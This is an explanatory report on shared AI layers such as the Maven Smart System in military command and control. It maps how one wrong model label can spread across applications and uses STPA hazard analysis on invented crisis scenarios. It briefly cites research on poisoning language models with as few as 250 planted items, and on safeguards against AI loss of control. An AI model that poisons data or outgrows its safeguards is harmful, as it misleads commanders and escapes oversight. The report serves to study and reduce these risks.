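# AI as Shared Infrastructure in Military Command and Control, and the Risk of Escalation by Miscalculation

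## Command and control, shared AI layers and miscalculation explained

Command and control (C2) is how a military commander learns what is happening, decides what to do and directs forces to do it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) includes personnel, facilities, equipment, communications and procedures in a C2 system, and places the commander, who holds the authority to decide, at the core.

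Militaries have used decision-support systems since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). These programs describe a situation or rank options while a person formally decides. Each job often had its own program. Armed forces are now moving many of those jobs onto a shared AI layer, a set of data, models and software agents that many military applications depend on at once. Software agents are programs that carry out a chain of tasks with little supervision. The US military's Maven Smart System has more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and Poland has signed a contract for the same software (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

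Miscalculation here means a decision about force based on a wrong estimate of the facts, of either side's strength, or of the adversary's intentions or likely response. A shared layer could help commanders make fewer wrong estimates by giving them fuller information. But it could also cause all of a commander's sources to repeat the same mistake, and the commander may then make a worse estimate with more confidence.

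### An unidentified aircraft near a border

NATO's routine monitoring of European airspace illustrates the steps. Its three air operations centres, in Spain, Germany and Norway, together monitor up to 30,000 air movements a day, according to NATO's air defence page of October 2026. Almost all are routine, but occasionally a radar picks up an aircraft that nobody can identify.

The radar is the sensor, and the report is the message that carries its track to an operations centre. There the track joins what air forces call the Recognised Air Picture, the overview that all the radar sites and control posts feed. The next step is assessment. The aircraft may have no working transponder, the device that broadcasts its identity, or its crew may not be answering the radio. Controllers call again, ask their civilian colleagues and look for a matching flight plan. The aircraft has often just had a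 malfunction, according to a NATO synopsis on the website of the 106th Rescue Wing, a US Air National Guard unit.

Then the commander weighs the options, which include doing nothing. Eurofighter, which makes one of the jets that fly these missions, stresses that NATO does not launch fighters every time there is an issue. If the commander wants a closer look, an order goes out to launch fighters. The military newspaper Stars and Stripes (April 2022) described one such order. A green blip appeared off northern Norway, a duty controller in a bunker at Uedem in western Germany called an "alpha scramble", and a Norwegian fighter took off to investigate what looked like a Russian plane gathering intelligence.

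The last step is feedback. The pilot flies alongside, reads the markings and radios back, and the centre corrects its picture. The Air Force's doctrine describes the commander's part as a continuous cycle of understanding, visualising, deciding and directing. The pilot's report is especially valuable in that cycle because what a person sees at close range does not depend on the radar or any database, so it can reveal errors made in the earlier steps.

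### The same case with separate tools, then with a shared layer

Suppose first that every step has its own tool. The controller sees radar tracks on one screen, flight plans are in a civilian database, an intelligence officer keeps a log of past Russian flights, and the fighter base reports its readiness by telephone. People carry the information from one tool to the next. This is slow, and information gets lost. For example, the flight plan that would identify the aircraft may go unread because it is filed under a slightly different call sign. But each handover also makes another person consider the question, and an intelligence officer who hears "possible bomber" is likely to ask why the controller thinks so.

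Now put a shared AI layer underneath. From the bottom up, it has these parts:

- Data connections bring in the radar tracks, flight plans, intelligence reports and fighter readiness.
- A common data model, which is an agreed way of recording things, joins them up. The radar's numbered track and the civilian database's cargo flight become a single record called an aircraft, with a single field for its identity.
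- AI models work on the records. One might classify the radar track while a language model summarises the written reports.
- Software agents string the steps together. An agent could query the flight-plan database, ask for a satellite image and draft a list of options for the commander.
- User applications are the screens people look at: the controller's air picture, the analyst's log, the alert board at the fighter base, the map at headquarters.

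Commercial products are already built roughly this way. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the American company Palantir that takes in satellite, radar, acoustic and social media data, analyzes it with vision and language models, alerts users when conditions they have set are met, and answers questions in plain English. Their description relies on Palantir's marketing, so it is better evidence of how the parts fit together than of how well they work.

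When the shared layer works well, it finds the stray flight plan in seconds. The aircraft is a cargo flight with a dead radio, and the commander either leaves the fighters on the ground or sends them up to help. If the classification model instead labels the track "probable military", it writes that label into the identity field. The language model then repeats the label in a summary, the agent drafts options for meeting a military aircraft, and the headquarters map shows a red symbol. A cautious controller may call the analyst for a second opinion, but the analyst is looking at the same record and gives the same label. The summary, the options, the map and the analyst seem to confirm the label independently, but all four rely on one guess by the classification model.

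### What "general-purpose" adds

The model that classifies radar tracks has one task, so its testers can define it, collect examples and count the mistakes. A general-purpose model, usually a large language model, is one that developers train broadly and people use for many tasks it wasn't separately designed for. The one that summarised the reports in the aircraft case could also translate an intercepted radio call, answer the commander's questions and draft the order. The next morning, a supply officer might use it to plan deliveries of spare parts. Nobody can list all its users in advance, so nobody can list all the ways its errors might matter.

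Governments and scholars also often use "general-purpose" to describe AI as a whole. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) defines AI as "a family of general-purpose technologies" with applications from the back office to the front line. AI is usually compared to electricity or the computer, and Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, examine this comparison more closely than most. Drawing on economic history, they identify three characteristics of a general-purpose technology. It has great room for continual improvement. It is pervasive, meaning that it has a variety of uses as well as many users (every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things together). Its benefits also depend on changes in the technologies around it.

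Factories illustrate that last mark. Owners who only swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Armed forces took decades to absorb electricity, eventually using it for searchlights, wireless telegraphy, submarine propulsion and aiming guns. Something similar may be happening now with AI. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says the most successful organisations changed how they operate rather than just automating what they already did.

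Ding and Dafoe expected the military benefits of AI to come slowly, perhaps not until around the 2050s if AI follows the same timetable as electricity. Shared layers have since spread quickly, but this does not refute their forecast, because the number of users does not measure military effectiveness.

Ding and Dafoe name one limit of the comparison, which is that some AI systems act autonomously and electricity does not. For C2, it probably matters more that a model produces content, whereas electric current carries none. A generator failure is obvious because the lights go out, but when a shared model fails, the applications that depend on it may keep running and show a wrong answer that looks just like a right one.

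### Whether "military AI" is one thing

In the Global Challenges Foundation's overview *Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Denise Garcia argues that bringing AI into military decisions makes miscalculation and misperception between adversaries more likely. Her reasons are that machine-learning systems can give unpredictable outputs in situations unlike their training data, and that faster operations leave less time for human judgement.

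Wood and colleagues think this way of talking is a mistake. They review many military systems and find that the problems differ, so a fair criticism of one may be irrelevant to another. With Clearview AI's facial recognition, the worry is bias and false matches. With Primer's software for analysing intercepted speech, the worry is more that it might flag a harmless local expression. GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool for searching policy documents, raises few concerns in their view, because people use it much more to find text than to write it. They quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre's remark that AI is an enabling technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, and conclude that the sensible question is whether a particular system is acceptable in a particular role. They would like people to drop the word "AI" from these debates as far as possible.

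Wood and colleagues are right about how to frame a testable claim. "AI raises the risk of miscalculation" cannot be checked until somebody specifies which model is doing what, and for whom, and Garcia's overview offers mechanisms but no measurements. But their argument works best for separate tools, and a shared layer is meant to connect them. If the same language model supports both policy search and intelligence summaries, intelligence staff urgently need to know about any flaw found in the search tool. Wood and colleagues come close to making this point when they warn that language models are risky even for back-office work. They cite research in which as few as 250 items of poisoned data (material an adversary plants for a model to train on) were enough to compromise a system. An assessment of a shared layer should therefore cover a model together with every application that depends on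 it, a much narrower scope than "military AI" but considerably wider than any one product.

### Miscalculation and the kinds of escalation

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds exist in people's minds, so one side can cross one without knowing it exists. The study distinguishes three ways escalation happens.

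Deliberate escalation is the straightforward case. In 1991 Iraq fired ballistic missiles at Israel to improve its position against the American-led coalition. Israel stayed out of the war, and the attempt failed.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a deliberate act crosses a threshold the adversary cares about, but the actor did not intend to cross it. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one target purely because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

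Accidental escalation starts with an act that no authorised leader intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

Miscalculation describes the estimate behind a decision, whereas the escalation terms describe an act and the intent behind it, so the two can overlap. They did in the Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964. Two days after a real attack on one of them, American destroyers spent hours defending themselves against attacks that never took place. The United States answered with air strikes on North Vietnamese naval facilities. Those strikes were intentional and properly authorised, but they were based on a false report. *Dangerous Thresholds* treats this kind of event as a mixture, deliberate in form but close to an accident in its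 cause.

That mixture deserves the most attention here because the bad day in the aircraft case could turn into it, with a wrong entry in the shared picture followed by a lawful order. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This counts against scenarios in which machines start wars that leaders have not authorised, but much less against the worry that leaders will authorise force because the shared picture is wrong. Miscalculation can also mean using too little force, as when the software labels a hostile aircraft as a cargo flight and the commander keeps the fighters on the ground.

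### Three choices about integration

How far one wrong label travels depends largely on three design choices.

When data is shared, the controller, the analyst and headquarters all work from the same record. They don't waste time on contradictory pictures, but they also lose the ability to check each other. NATO's three operations centres cover overlapping areas so that air command continues if one of them goes down. If all three relied on a single identification model, the overlap would still protect against the loss of a centre, but not against an error in the model.

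Coupling is how directly one step triggers the next. The label "probable military" might stay on a screen until someone acts on it, or it might alert the fighter base and a missile battery within a second. An arrangement is tightly coupled when there is little chance to catch an error between steps. The opposite is slack, which is spare time, capacity or alternatives that let people find a mistake before it takes effect.

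Automation is about which steps software does and which a person does. The UK Ministry of Defence describes it as a scale. At the low end, a human operates everything. At the next levels, the system assists the operator, then carries out pre-set tasks that the operator starts, then acts under supervision in specified conditions. At the high end, it makes independent decisions within goals that humans define.

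The three choices are easy to confuse because a vendor may sell them as one package, but they can vary separately. Software could identify every aircraft without human help and still pass its answer to an officer who has ten minutes to question it, which is high automation with loose coupling. People could also do every step by hand under a rule that each must act immediately on what the previous person reports, which is tight coupling without automation.

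The engineers who design a shared layer, the officials who approve it and the reviewers who judge whether it is safe have to settle these matters. They should first map what the layer connects, so that they know what they are automating before they set the level of automation. Then they can trace how an error might lead to escalation, and test the models both for reliability in wartime conditions and for the advice they give in a crisis. They can use the results to decide on data sharing, coupling and automation, and to plan for the loss of a model, a supplier or a data centre. Nuclear warning and command need separate limits. They also have to consider the other side's commanders, who will be watching the same border and may misread what they see.

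## Mapping what the shared layer connects

A reviewer assessing a shared layer first needs an inventory of its data sources, models, software agents, applications and user groups. The inventory should also list the weapon interfaces, the points where information leaves the platform as an instruction to a weapon or its crew. The reviewer can then make a dependency map by drawing an arrow from each item to whatever relies on it. Following the arrows lets the reviewer mark the items that many functions share.

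The map for the unidentified aircraft would fit on one sheet of paper, with arrows from the identity field to everything that repeated its label. Real platforms are far bigger. The Maven Smart System (MSS) is a good one to practise on because a fair amount of information about it is public, although most of it comes from the officials who run the system and the company that sells it.

### From drone video to a command platform

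Project Maven began in 2017 as a narrow effort to deal with drone video. American drones recorded more than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Satellites make the problem worse. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

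Project Maven's engineers used computer vision, meaning models that find and label objects in pictures, to point analysts to the footage worth watching. Google helped at first but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that even the best vision models are useless to analysts who have to switch between eight disconnected screens. The team had built MSS to solve this problem by putting detections, other intelligence and planning tools on one screen. People use "Maven" for both MSS and the wider programme, which includes the vision models that feed MSS, so an inventory should list the two separately.

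Stanley said in a public demonstration in March 2026 that MSS replaces "eight or nine systems", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. Defense One reported that he later put the number at "six, eight, ten". Whether the old systems still run behind the new screen matters more than their exact number, because staff could check a doubtful entry against one of them only if the Pentagon has not switched it off.

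The shared platform seems to save a lot of work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that his people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and about 3 percent analysing it. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a gain that bears more directly on miscalculation. Planners used to gather operational and logistics information separately and combine them in documents and slides. After the Pentagon's AI office connected two large data systems, planners could see immediately whether supplies would support a proposed operation. That makes a commander less likely to overrate his own side's strength, which counts in favour of sharing data. The evidence is modest, because GAO was reporting what officials told it and did not count wrong estimates before and after the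 change.

### What goes in, and how a strike order comes out

In 2024 the MSS deployment at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. CSIS takes that figure from the journalist Katrina Manson and adds that industry sources say it has since risen significantly. Pentagon officials wrote of "thousands of discrete data streams" in budget papers for 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). The two figures are not comparable, because the first covers one command and the second covers the whole platform, and because a single source, such as a fleet of drones, might supply hundreds of streams.

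The sources include drone video, satellite images, ground radar, intercepted signals, written documents, troop records and supply data. They also change quickly, so a month-old inventory may already be wrong. Stanley testified that his teams had added new signals intelligence and had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours.

Several kinds of model then work on the data. Vision models look for possible targets in live video and draw a yellow box around each one, and people are supposed to review the labels. Language models sit in a layer that Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS lists three tools there, based on unpublished Palantir documents:

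- Maven Threads lets users analyse documents that they upload.
- Maven Agent Studio gives them interactive assistants that can draw on the organisation's own information.
- Maven Logic lets them build and release new functions that run on language models, without writing code.

Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also search thousands of the vision models' detections for patterns over time. The map therefore needs arrows from one model to another. A language model's report of a vehicle build-up may be based entirely on labels from a vision model.

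A strike order starts with a detection, which the user selects ("left click, right click, left click", as Stanley put it) and moves into a workflow. The software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could attack the target, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on surveillance feeds. CSIS does not specify whether the order reaches a crew as a message or goes into a weapon system as data. Anyone compiling an inventory has to find this out for every weapon, because a crew that reads the order has a chance to question it.

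In the published accounts of the war with Iran, a person makes the selection at each stage. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the many viewers who concluded from the March demonstration that AI was running the war were wrong. But nearly everything that person looks at comes through the same platform, including the video that shows whether the strike worked. A strike assessment that uses the same feeds as the original detection gives much weaker protection against a mistaken label than a direct look, such as the fighter pilot had in the aircraft case.

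The map should also show where people check things, since far fewer people may be doing the checking than before. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used MSS with about 20 people in its targeting cell. According to the assessment, they matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that drew on more than 2,000 staff. This does not establish that the smaller cell made as few mistakes, because the comparison is about performance in finding and processing targets, and an exercise is easier than a war.

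### Who uses Maven

MSS reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Stanley testified on 14 May 2026 that it had over 50,000. Harper reported that in September another senior official, James Mazol, put the total at over 100,000 but dated the 50,000 figure to January. CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 users for the spring, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. It therefore seems more likely that Stanley was using an old number than that most of the growth came after May.

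The number of accounts is also a poor measure of dependence. Stanley spoke of over 50,000 users but only hundreds working on the platform at the same time. A list of which groups rely on it, and for what, is more useful. All the US combatant commands, which direct operations in a region or a field such as transport, use MSS. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Marine Corps units at every level have been able to get accounts since 1 October 2026. A person familiar with the work told Vincent that this covers unclassified, secret and top secret versions. The Coast Guard wants the system too, according to *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Reviewers should map each classification level separately, since the same application may run on different data or an older model at another level.

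Stanley testified to Congress that MSS provides a single display for decision-makers from the forward-deployed operator up to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the President. This matters more than any of the totals because, if his description is accurate, a wrong entry could reach the people who decide on war with no separately compiled picture in between.

### The War Data Platform and GenAI.mil

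The War Data Platform and Advana, the older Pentagon data system it grew out of, also belong on the map. Advana still supports financial management and audits. Stanley described the new platform as the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence. His team has set up two-way data sharing with GATES, which tracks air cargo and passengers, and TRAC2ES, which tracks the evacuation of patients. The map should show these links with arrows in both directions, because a mistake can travel back into the source as easily as a correction.

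Little public information exists about the War Data Platform, and Stanley did not specify how much of Maven's data passes through it. Officials had told GAO a year earlier that the department would have no single data repository or integration layer. The two statements could both be true if the data stays in many databases while one platform selects the value that users see. Every user would then depend on the same selection rule.

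GenAI.mil is a portal that has given Pentagon staff access to commercial language models since December 2025. It started with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, Mazol said 1.7 million people had used it, about half a million of them heavily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another official.

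Staff also use the portal to build agents. One official spoke of 100,000 agents in April, and Stanley told Congress in May that the platform had deployed over 60,000. Staff may have created many that they never used. Most of this is office work, but some of it may bear on command and control. Stanley's examples include agents that give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, and Mazol plans to bring the newest commercial models to the secret and top secret networks. In September Stanley said the department was still looking at how to map the workflows its agents carry out.

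### CJADC2 and responsibility for the whole map

MSS is one of several programmes that serve Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's concept for connecting selected American systems on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and for sharing data with allies. Officials first promoted CJADC2 as linking "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely consider this idea unrealistic.

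GAO found in April 2025 that, six years into the effort, the Pentagon still had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 or measure its progress. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to it. GAO listed large data-sharing projects at eight commands, plus further efforts in the military departments, the Missile Defense Agency, the nuclear command system and the intelligence agencies. Those lists would make a good start on an inventory, but they do not show how the projects connect to one another. The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and partly accepted the third, and GAO lists all three as open.

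GAO treats the parallel projects mainly as a source of delay and waste, and it is probably right about the cost. But some duplication is worth paying for to prevent miscalculation, because conflicting outputs from two systems can alert a commander to an error. Distinguishing useful duplication from waste requires a map of what the shared layer connects.

From 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced Maven's vision models, while the Pentagon's AI office paid for the licences and managed the text functions. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to consolidate MSS under the AI office and, by the end of September, make it a programme of record, meaning a formally approved programme with lasting funding. The Pentagon asked for more than $1.5 billion to expand access to MSS in 2027.

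Public reporting up to late November does not confirm that officials met the deadline. In August a Pentagon official was still talking about evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*. DefenseScoop's *DOD maps out plan for new enterprise command-and-control program office, C2 suite* reported that officials have also considered combining MSS and another system, Edge Data Mesh, into an "Enterprise C2 Suite".

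The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also changed its name, becoming the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change follows a presidential order on terminology and does not mark a technical advance. Later that month, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was directing the Maven programme, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). This makes the mapping harder, because each item on the map needs an owner who can tell reviewers what has changed.

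### NATO, Britain and China

NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought its own version of MSS for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters structure that runs its military operations. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) calls Maven a flagship element of the alliance's intelligence and surveillance programme. Stanley testified that an environment hosting the War Data Platform supports American, NATO and European Union assistance to Ukraine. It is not public whether the American and NATO versions of MSS run the same vision models or exchange labels. If they do, agreement between an American headquarters and a NATO one would be weaker confirmation than it appears.

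Legal agreements also affect which countries the shared layer can connect. The United States may have data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, but officials told GAO that the two cannot join the same data-sharing environment unless they also have an agreement with each other.

The UK's nearest counterpart is the Digital Targeting Web, a plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the British forces. The Ministry of Defence announced it in 2025, with more than £1 billion of funding and a target date of 2027. There is little evidence about its progress. In *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), published before the announcement, the House of Commons Defence Committee urged the ministry to find the gaps in its digital infrastructure and data management, and found that it too often treated AI as a novelty. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal,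 told the inquiry that good people were working in "a slightly fragmented system".

Even less is certain about China. Mishra and colleagues report that in 2020 its leadership affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, as a goal of military modernisation, and that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request. They also describe researchers at Xi'an Technological University who used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. This is good evidence of intent and research, but it does not establish that Chinese commanders have a common platform like Maven, or which functions would share a model if they do.

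### Finding hidden sharing

Applications that look unrelated can call the same model. Besides the document tool and the assistants, MSS has a feature that helps staff decide which intelligence they may release to allies, which includes a policy library that runs on a language model. CSIS reports that Anthropic had supplied the language models behind MSS up to the time of writing. An officer who used the document tool to check an assistant's reading of a report could therefore have been using the same model twice. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic and wants several suppliers. Having several would help with this problem only if someone records which model each application calls.

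Systems can also share a supplier. The Army is building a Next Generation Command and Control system, and the American defence company Anduril leads the work on its common data layer. The system uses Palantir's Foundry software, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The Maven Smart System (MSS) also runs on Palantir's platform. A common supplier does not prove that the two systems would fail together, since they may run different versions on different machines. The map should therefore record the supplier, the software version and the running copy separately.

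Indirect sharing is harder to spot. The table gives an invented example, much simpler than Maven but with similar parts. The vision model reads drone video and writes what it finds into the target records.

| Application | Uses directly | Depends on indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Target list | Target records | Vision model, drone video |
| Intelligence summary | Target records, written reports, language model | Vision model, drone video |
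| Strike planner | Target records, unit locations, fuel data | Vision model, drone video |
| Supply forecast | Strike planner, fuel data | Target records, unit locations, vision model, drone video |
| Intelligence release checker | Policy library, language model | Nothing further |

No application calls the vision model directly, so a list of direct connections would make it look unimportant. Following the arrows back shows that four of the five applications depend on it, while only two depend on the language model. A fuel forecast can change because the vision model mislabelled a truck in a drone video, which the supply officer probably would not expect.

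Design documents record only what the engineers intended, so reviewers should compare them with logs of the calls that the software actually makes. They can also disconnect one component during an exercise and see what else stops or changes. Reviewers will need to repeat both checks because outside companies can build applications for MSS, and users can create new functions in Maven Logic without an engineer, which will create connections that nobody planned centrally. The finished map will need protection, since an adversary could use it to choose which component to attack first.

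## Tracing how errors could lead to escalation

The finished map shows where a wrong entry could spread, but not which of those paths could lead to war. Identifying them requires a hazard analysis, in which the reviewer starts from the outcome to be avoided, works back to the decisions that could cause it, and then looks for reasons someone might make those decisions.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is one method for tracing how errors could lead to escalation. Older methods mostly break a system into parts and estimate how likely each part is to fail. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that this misses accidents in which no part fails. In one of their examples, the Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors sent a false touchdown signal as the legs unfolded, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew about these false signals, but nobody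 had put them in the software's requirements. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) extends the point to AI: a system can end up in a dangerous state even when every model in it works exactly as its developers trained it to.

Applying STPA to AI is fairly new. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a US defence briefing, presents it as a way for several disciplines to evaluate risk together. Charnetzki (2025), in *T&E of AI Enabled System Case Study*, applied STPA to a language-model tool in a fictional intelligence analysis. Such work is far from routine. Participants in the workshop behind FAS's *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to put more AI into nuclear command.

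### An invented crisis in a strait

Arden and Belmar are invented countries that both claim a small island. Arden keeps a garrison there and supplies it by ship. When Belmar announces a naval exercise in the strait, Arden sends a frigate to escort the next supply ship. Arden's government tells fleet headquarters to get the supplies through and to use force only in self-defence.

Headquarters and the frigate use the same AI layer, which labels vessels, summarises intercepted messages and drafts options. On the second morning, four Belmar patrol boats leave harbour at high speed to rescue the crew of a sinking fishing boat. They head towards the frigate, and nobody in Arden knows yet that they are on a rescue.

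The first step in STPA is to list the losses to prevent. Arden's reviewers list a war that neither government wanted, the deaths of sailors or civilians, and a garrison that runs out of supplies. They include the last because otherwise the analysis would favour leaving the frigate in port.

Next come the hazards. A hazard is a condition of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with a nuclear power plant, whose designers cannot control the wind but can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. For Arden, Belmar's reaction is like the wind, so the reviewers write hazards about Arden's own forces:

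- Arden's forces fire on vessels that are neither attacking nor about to attack.
- Arden's forces leave a real attack unanswered.
- Arden's use of force goes beyond the limits its government set.

"The model mislabels a boat" is one possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. Reviewers who write it down this early may overlook other causes.

Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, a rule that the system must keep. Arden's forces must not fire on vessels that are neither attacking nor about to attack. A second constraint is that if they do, headquarters must find out and stop any further firing. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) contains a similar pair for AI models. Safeguards must match what a model can do, and if they no longer do, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Arden would need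 the paper's two constraints whenever a supplier replaced the model in its shared layer with a more capable one.

### From orders back to causes

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what reports they get back. Arden's government directs fleet headquarters, headquarters directs the frigate's captain, and the captain directs the weapons crew. Reports travel back up the chain. They all act on their beliefs about the situation, which they update as reports come in.

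The shared layer belongs on the upward arrows because it supplies labels and summaries. If it can alert the weapons crew without a person's approval, the reviewers must also draw it as a commander. The diagram also shows gaps. For example, Arden's headquarters learns about Belmar's navy only through sensors and intercepted messages, and has no way to ask the navy a question.

In the third step, reviewers consider four ways each order could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas hold that there are no others.

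| How an order can go wrong | Example in the strait |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The captain does not order defensive fire while boats are attacking |
| Somebody gives it in the wrong circumstances | The captain orders fire while the boats are on a rescue mission |
| It comes too early, too late or out of sequence | Headquarters permits firing before anyone has sent a radio warning |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The frigate keeps jamming Belmar's radar after the boats have turned back |

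These entries describe the true circumstances. The fourth step, which looks for causes, covers what the captain believed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), for example, attributes a lander crash like the one on Mars to software that wrongly registered the craft as already on the ground.

A similar explanation for the strait incident is that a model labeled the boats "attack formation" because they were moving fast and close together, and the captain believed the label and opened fire. The reviewers also have to consider other explanations. The distress call may have reached Arden's coastguard but not the shared layer. The label may have been correct and the captain may have ignored it. Charnetzki's list of hazards includes users who rely on the tool too little as well as too much. Or the captain may have ordered a warning shot that landed too close. Each cause needs a different fix, such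 as showing distress calls next to vessel tracks.

### How far to trust the list

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. They are among the method's main promoters, so independent trials deserve more weight. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an exercise in which one team used a security version of STPA to protect an AI-run surveillance system while another team planned attacks on it. The method helped the defenders prepare for 10 of the 21 attacks, but they had not anticipated the other 11, so a finished STPA table does not prove that the analysis is complete.

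The analysis also contains no probabilities, because STPA considers worst cases. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that for nuclear command, officials should estimate the probability of an accidental launch under each arrangement of AI and other components, and keep it below a set threshold. Such estimates would help Arden choose between fixes, but they would depend on guesses about how people behave in crises, which are rare and never alike. It seems more sensible to use STPA to find the causes and then measure those that can be tested, such as how often the model mislabels a rescue boat.

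Most of the stories that reviewers would find in the strait follow one of five paths.

### A false or stale picture

A wrong label, like the one on the rescue boats, is the most obvious error that could lead to escalation, and the Gulf of Tonkin strikes began in much the same way. Old data can do as much damage. Suppose a satellite found the boats 40 minutes ago and the frigate's radar found the supply ship five seconds ago. If the map draws both positions with the same kind of symbol, the captain may fire at boats that have since turned away. The map could fade old positions if each piece of data carried a record of its provenance, meaning where it came from, when it was collected and how it changed afterwards.

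The political scientist Barry Posen gave the classic account of how wars widen without anyone choosing to widen them. Writing for the Modern War Institute, the strategic studies scholar James Johnson lists Posen's main causes as the fog of war, the security dilemma and offensive military doctrine. The fog of war, meaning the confusion that surrounds any fighting, fits this path best. AI could help a great deal here, because the distress call exists and software that finds it in time removes the reason to shoot.

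### A correct picture with a wrong reading of intent

On the third day Belmar sends its submarines to sea and scatters its missile launchers along the coast. Its admirals fear that the frigate is the start of something larger and don't want to lose the submarines in port. Arden's shared layer records every movement correctly, but Arden would see the same movements if Belmar were preparing to attack.

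This is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. Robert Jervis, who wrote the best-known work on the dilemma, also observed that a leader who already thinks another state is hostile will take ambiguous information about it as confirmation, but would interpret the same information about a friendly country more favorably (quoted in Johnson 2023, *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*).

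Better sensors do little to solve this problem and may make it worse by showing Arden more movements to worry about. If an analyst has entered "hostile" in Belmar's record, a shared layer can spread that assumption through every summary, as happened with the wrong label in the aircraft case. A model could instead draft the innocent explanation next to the threatening one, but testing is needed to find out whether models do so in a crisis.

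### An action wider than leaders intended

Now suppose the boats really do attack. The captain asks for options, and the planning software ranks them by their chance of stopping the attack. The top-ranked plan is to hit both the boats and the coastal radar that guides them. Headquarters approves it as self-defence. But Belmar also relies on that radar to warn its capital of air raids, so its leaders conclude that a bigger war has begun.

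Nothing has malfunctioned and everyone had the authority to act, so this is inadvertent escalation, like the use of cruise missiles in Bosnia. *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992) argues that ordinary fighting on land, at sea or in the air could naturally create pressure to use nuclear weapons in this way. *Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Posen, 1982) had warned that leaders must recognise such pressures in advance to avoid making decisions they never wanted. Offensive doctrine adds to the danger, because a force that trains to blind its enemy at the outset will tend to have a strike on the radar ready.

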